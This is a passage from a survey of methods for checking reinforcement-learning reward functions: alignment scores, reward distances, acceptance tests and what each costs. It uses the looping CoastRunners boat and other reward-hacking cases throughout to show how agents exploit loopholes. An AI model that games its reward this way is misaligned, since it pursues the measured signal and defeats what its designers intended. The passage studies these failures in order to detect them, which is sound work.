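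The sample is biased towards the optimiser search in the last column, because eleven of the twelve failures became known when an optimiser found the behaviour. The search misses the one exception, the driving rewards. The sample is also biased towards reading, because the review questions were written with hindsight. Reviewers look for repeatable rewards, for example, because of cases like the bicycle and the boat. People also may not carry out the checks well. A few lines of arithmetic expose P25's mistake, yet 53% of the experts in that study submitted a reward that failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

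### The loop race with and without the loop

The boat race modelled on CoastRunners gives 10 for finishing and 1 for each target hit. Suppose a stakeholder ranks three runs:

| Run | Stakeholder's rank | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Fast finish, three targets | 1 | 13 |
| Slow finish, one target | 2 | 11 |
| Standing still | 3 | 0 |

The returns rank the boats in the same order as the stakeholder does, so the alignment score is 1.0. The score falls if we add a boat that circles the targets for the whole race and earns 30. The stakeholder ranks this boat above only the one that stands still, but the reward function ranks it first. Four of the six pairs are then in the right order and two are reversed, so the score is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33.

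The two cases use the same reward function and differ only in which behaviors the runs cover. Recordings of ordinary players would probably never include the circling boat, but runs from agents partly trained on the reward might, so it is worth adding a few of those to the set. Muslimani and colleagues suggest both human demonstrations and agents partly trained on various rewards as sources of runs. Demonstrations are less useful for finding loopholes.

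Software can sometimes generate a run that nobody thought to imagine, such as the boat circling in the lagoon. The random totals that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use could include 28 target hits and no finish. However, the totals come from ranges that a language model estimates to be likely. If a designer or model set the range at 0 to 3, on the assumption that a boat hits each target once, the totals would exclude the loop.

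Distances between rewards also compare them one step at a time, so they can understate small rewards that an agent accumulates over many steps. Suppose the reference reward is 10 for finishing and 0 otherwise, and the distance is a simplified version of EPIC that skips the correction for shaping. The boat's reward is then 0.08 from the reference on the 40 steps of a fast finish. Adding the 100 steps of the circling boat raises the distance only to 0.24, far below the 0.71 expected of unrelated rewards, because the single step worth 10 dominates the correlation and the 30 small rewards have little effect on it.

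### Do the metrics predict what a trained agent does?

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) reports the largest direct test. The researchers studied four systems in which a language model writes reward functions, trains agents on them and revises them over five rounds. After each round, they measured the best reward function's EPIC distance from the hand-written reward supplied with the task. They compared this distance with the agent's benchmark score, which measures task success separately from the training reward.

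| | Ten robot-arm tasks (Meta-World) | Four simple robots (MuJoCo) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the reference | about 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.45 |
| Distance of random rewards from the reference | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Rank correlation of distance with benchmark score | −0.08 | +0.08 |

Overall, a reward function's distance from the reference barely predicted how well its agent would do. On single tasks the correlation reached 0.4 in either direction, so agents with closer rewards did somewhat better on some tasks and somewhat worse on others. Revising the rewards did not bring them closer to the reference. On the robot-arm tasks, the distance rose significantly in 10 of 40 system-task combinations and fell in one.

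The design made a strong correlation unlikely. It included only the best reward of each round, which removed most of the bad ones. The 1,024 steps in each sample came from a competent policy, and loopholes are hard to detect in such samples. On six of the ten robot-arm tasks, the published systems already scored close to the maximum, so the ranking of their agents there was probably mostly noise. The reference reward for these tasks is also heavily shaped, so a reward function that guides the arm differently but equally well would be far from it.

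Language models wrote all of these reward functions, and their mistakes may differ from people's. Human drafts might include more wrong signs and forgotten terms, which should be easier to detect with a distance metric. The metric separated sensible rewards from random ones here, but it could not be used to identify the best of the sensible ones.

Skalse and colleagues found a much higher correlation of 0.778 between EPIC distance and regret, but on an easier test. They weighted every state and action equally and used random reward pairs, so the rewards in many pairs were probably very different from each other. Even on this test, the correlation fell to 0.052 when they kept EPIC's correction for shaping but changed how they normalised and compared the rewards.

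Two other results point to the same difficulty. Ma and colleagues measured how closely each machine-written racing reward matched GT Sophy's, and found a correlation of only −0.177 between that measure and the resulting agent's finishing position. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) used image models of four sizes as rewards for a humanoid that had to kneel. The distance between the reward and human labels shrank smoothly as the models grew, but the success rate was 0% for the three smaller models and 100% for the largest. The distance ordered the models correctly but did not show where the success rate would jump. The kneeling experiment covered one task with two training runs per model, and its rewards were learned, so it is only suggestive for hand-written ones.

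### Why can a distant reward train a good agent?

Many reward functions have the same best policy. For example, a small enough bonus for waiting in the charging bay changes the reward function's distance from the reference but not the delivery robot's best policy.

An error in the reward can even speed up learning, as Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove for policy gradient methods. These methods make a behaviour more likely when it earns more than the current average. In the simplest version of their model, each behaviour has a score that determines its probability, and the score grows at a rate of

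probability of the behaviour × (its reward − the average reward).

Suppose a robot arm misses the brick 60% of the time, lifts and holds it 39% of the time, and stacks it 1% of the time. The rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the average is 0.205. The score for holding grows at 0.39 × 0.295 = 0.115, and the score for stacking at 0.01 × 0.795 = 0.008. The score for holding grows about 14 times as fast only because the arm holds the brick more often than it stacks it. If the designer sets the reward for holding to 0, despite considering it better than missing, the average falls to 0.01, the score for holding starts to shrink, and only the score for stacking grows.

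This resembles what happened to the robot arm that never stacked its Lego brick. It also means that a reward function can train a better agent by reversing some of a stakeholder's preferences or treating them as ties. Shang and colleagues found a similar effect in language models, where rewarding partly correct answers can slow learning if the model is much more likely to give those than fully correct ones.

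Their theory also shows that a wrong reward for a behaviour has little effect over a limited period of training if the agent rarely shows that behaviour at first. For this guarantee to hold over longer training, the behaviour's starting probability must be exponentially smaller, so a rare loophole may have no effect in a short run but matter in a long one. The proofs cover single decisions and simple policies, so they are more useful for explaining these effects than for predicting them in a robot.

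Most of the damaging errors reward bad behaviour too highly. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, say that overgenerous rewards account for most of the examples Krakovna and colleagues collected. They repair such rewards after training, using people's preferences between runs by the trained agent and runs by a safer one, and observe that correcting a few steps may be enough. Alignment scores and reward distances treat rewards that are too high and too low alike and average over the whole sample. A designer who sees a disagreement should therefore check its direction, because a failure that is rewarded too highly is more urgent than a partial success that is rewarded too little.

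### False alarms

A check that rejects good reward functions wastes work and may lead designers to replace a reward that trains well with one that doesn't. For example, requiring shaping to be potential-based would have caught the faulty bicycle reward, but it would also have rejected the published Lego reward, which solved the task, and the simple shaping used in most successful robotics work.

Checking distance from a reference reward function has a similar problem. In Ma and colleagues' main experiment, three of ten runs produced agents that finished in better positions than GT Sophy. Their reward functions generally differed a lot from GT Sophy's, even after the researchers adjusted the weights to match, so a strict limit on distance might have rejected them.

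The Lunar Lander study in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* allows a rough count of the failures that alignment scores would have caught. Five of the 11 reward functions produced agents that landed on the pad at least 60% of the time, and the other six did much worse.

| Reject scores below | Bad rewards rejected | Good rewards rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.7 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 5 |

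These cut-offs were chosen after seeing the results, so a new project should expect them to work less well. The lower one is still the better choice for automatic rejection. A score between the two is a reason to look at the misordered pairs.

Whether a failed acceptance test is a false alarm can depend on how a valid reward is defined. Seven of nine driving rewards failed the crash test, but the research teams that described their methods had all adjusted their rewards until the car drove acceptably. The failures are real faults for a car that learns on real roads or drives on ice, but someone who cares only about the final policy could call them false alarms.

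A check can also raise no false alarms because it is too easy to pass. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that, while developing a new system, the researchers tested whether each new reward function gave an expert's runs a higher return than random ones. None of roughly 600 candidates failed, and the researchers dropped the test. Almost any sensible reward for moving a robot arm would pass it.

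### What the checks cost

| Check | What it needs | Labour or computing time | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Code, environment rules, record of agreements | Up to a day for several reviewers | No measurements for reward functions |
| Tracing | Stakeholders who can explain their requirements | An hour or two for six terms, then upkeep | Useful shaping that isn't potential-based |
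| Acceptance tests | Pairs of runs with agreed verdicts | Perhaps minutes per pair, seconds to calculate | Wrong order among outcomes the trained agent avoids |
| Reference reward | A trusted reward and a broad sample | Seconds to calculate, longer to validate the reference | Harmless differences in guidance |
| Rankings | Varied runs and a patient stakeholder | 12 runs for a rough score, over 100 comparisons for similar rewards | Good rewards with middling scores |
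| Cheap search | A small model or a simulator, and someone to watch | Minutes for a planner, up to days for short training | Behaviour possible only in the simplified model |

Even the short training runs in Gran Turismo took about two days each, a fifth as long as the full run. Four rounds of five agents would take about 40 days on one set of machines, although a team with more machines could run them in parallel. Running a planner in a small model takes minutes, so it makes sense to try that first.

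Rankings may take the most human time. In the Lunar Lander study, one researcher had to judge 148 pairs of clips before any participant could begin.

Judged only by time, a one-day check is worth doing before a ten-day training run if it prevents a wasted run at least one time in ten. When training takes five minutes, it is quicker to train the agent and watch it. But the main reason to check is to catch faults that people would not notice by watching, such as excessive force, or that would do harm after the agent is in use. For those faults, the length of the training run matters much less.

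### Has anyone tested these practices in advance?

No published trial appears to compare teams that review, trace and test their reward functions with teams that don't. The closest is the Lunar Lander study, which randomly assigned practitioners to work with or without the alignment score, trained agents only afterwards, and found that the score helped. But both groups saw the returns for 15 of the pairs the expert had judged, so both had a kind of acceptance test. The study therefore measured the benefit of adding a summary number, and it judged success by whether agents landed successfully, not by whether the reward functions had loopholes.

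*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes CARD, an automated system that screens new reward functions against successful and failed runs saved from earlier training. If a function does not usually score the successes higher, CARD sends it back to the language model that wrote it without training an agent. On 12 robot-arm tasks, CARD did as well as or better than the systems it was compared with, and on three it beat rewards written by human experts. Its results got worse on some tasks when the researchers removed the feedback from this test. They do not appear to have counted how many rejected rewards would have trained an agent well.

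*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared CARD with other systems. CARD used about a tenth as many training steps and did worse, though by less than the difference in training might suggest. It probably used fewer steps mostly because it wrote one reward function per round while the others wrote eight, so we can infer little about the screening test from the reduction.

CARD's test can also miss failures because it compares average reward per step. It uses the average so that failed runs don't score higher merely by lasting longer. In the loop race, a fast finish earns 13 in 40 steps, or 0.325 per step, and circling earns 30 in 100 steps, or 0.30 per step. The fast finish scores higher on average, so the reward function passes the test, although an agent trained to maximise total reward would circle.

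A proper trial would not be difficult to set up. Researchers could give reviewers a mix of sound reward functions and ones with known faults, assign the checks at random, and train the agents only after the reviewers had recorded their verdicts. Sound reward functions are essential because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The existing dataset of four environments with deliberately misspecified rewards could supply some of the faults, but reviewers should not have seen them before.
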